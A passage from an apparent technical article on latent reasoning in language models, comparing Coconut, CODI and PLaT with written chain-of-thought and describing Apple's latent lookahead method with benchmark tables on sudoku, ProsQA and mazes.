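| Written reasoning | 25.6 | 350 | 35% | 50% | 93% |
| Coconut | 6 | 101 | 33% | 28% | 58% |
| CODI | 6 | 240 | 40% | 55% | 72% |
| PLaT | 12.8 | 238 | 18% | 36% | 81% |

CODI did slightly better than written reasoning with a quarter of the passes, so a few continuous thoughts can replace a short written solution. Coconut almost matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but fell far behind on the larger model. It did no better on a Llama model with three billion parameters, where it scored 28%, against 59% for written reasoning. These are school problems with short solutions, and the models are tiny compared with Astra.

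When PLaT makes 128 attempts at a question with Llama 1B, every attempt uses the same plan vectors, because the planner is deterministic. The attempts differ only in how the decoder samples the words. A single attempt is correct for 36% of questions, while at least one of the 128 is correct for 81%, so for many questions the same plan leads to both right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage when another program can pick out the correct answer. But such a plan is an incomplete thought, because the sampling still decides something as basic as the result of a sum.

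### Looking ahead before choosing a token

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents latent lookahead, a method from Apple that uses continuous states to draft the coming tokens. The paper illustrates the need for it with a small sudoku in which every row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The first empty cell could be 1 or 3, but a later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to account for the later cell before it writes the first number.

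At selected positions, the model does the following:

1. It feeds its last hidden state back in as an extra input, and repeats this until it has a chosen number of latent states, τ.
2. It runs once more over the text and all the latent states. In this run, the latent states can attend to one another in both directions, so a guess about a later token can correct the guess about the first.
3. It outputs the next token, using the first latent state.

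Latent lookahead trains its latent states on the same targets as the heads in multi-token prediction. But multi-token prediction usually affects only training, while latent lookahead also runs extra passes during generation to improve its prediction of the next token.

The number of passes grows with τ, because each latent state depends on the one before it. If the model drafted ten tokens at every position, it would need roughly ten times as many passes to write a text, so Noci and colleagues use the method only at some positions. In training, they prevent latent states for different positions from attending to one another, so the model can compute the drafts for all positions together, in about τ passes per training update.

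They compared the method with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which are meaningless extra tokens like filler, except that the model trains with them. The two sudoku tests used 19 and 70 extra tokens, and ProsQA, a set of logic questions, used 5. Each number matched the length of the answer, so there were enough extra tokens for a draft of the whole answer.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
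|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Latent lookahead gives the model more positions and more serial work, while pause tokens give it only more positions. Pause tokens alone provided about half the gain on the small sudoku but none on the large one, which suggests that the large puzzle needs the serial work. But the lookahead model also learned from additional targets, which may account for part of its advantage.

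Noci and colleagues also tried having the model output all the drafted tokens together, as a multi-token predictor would. The model did better when it kept only the first token and did not commit to the others.
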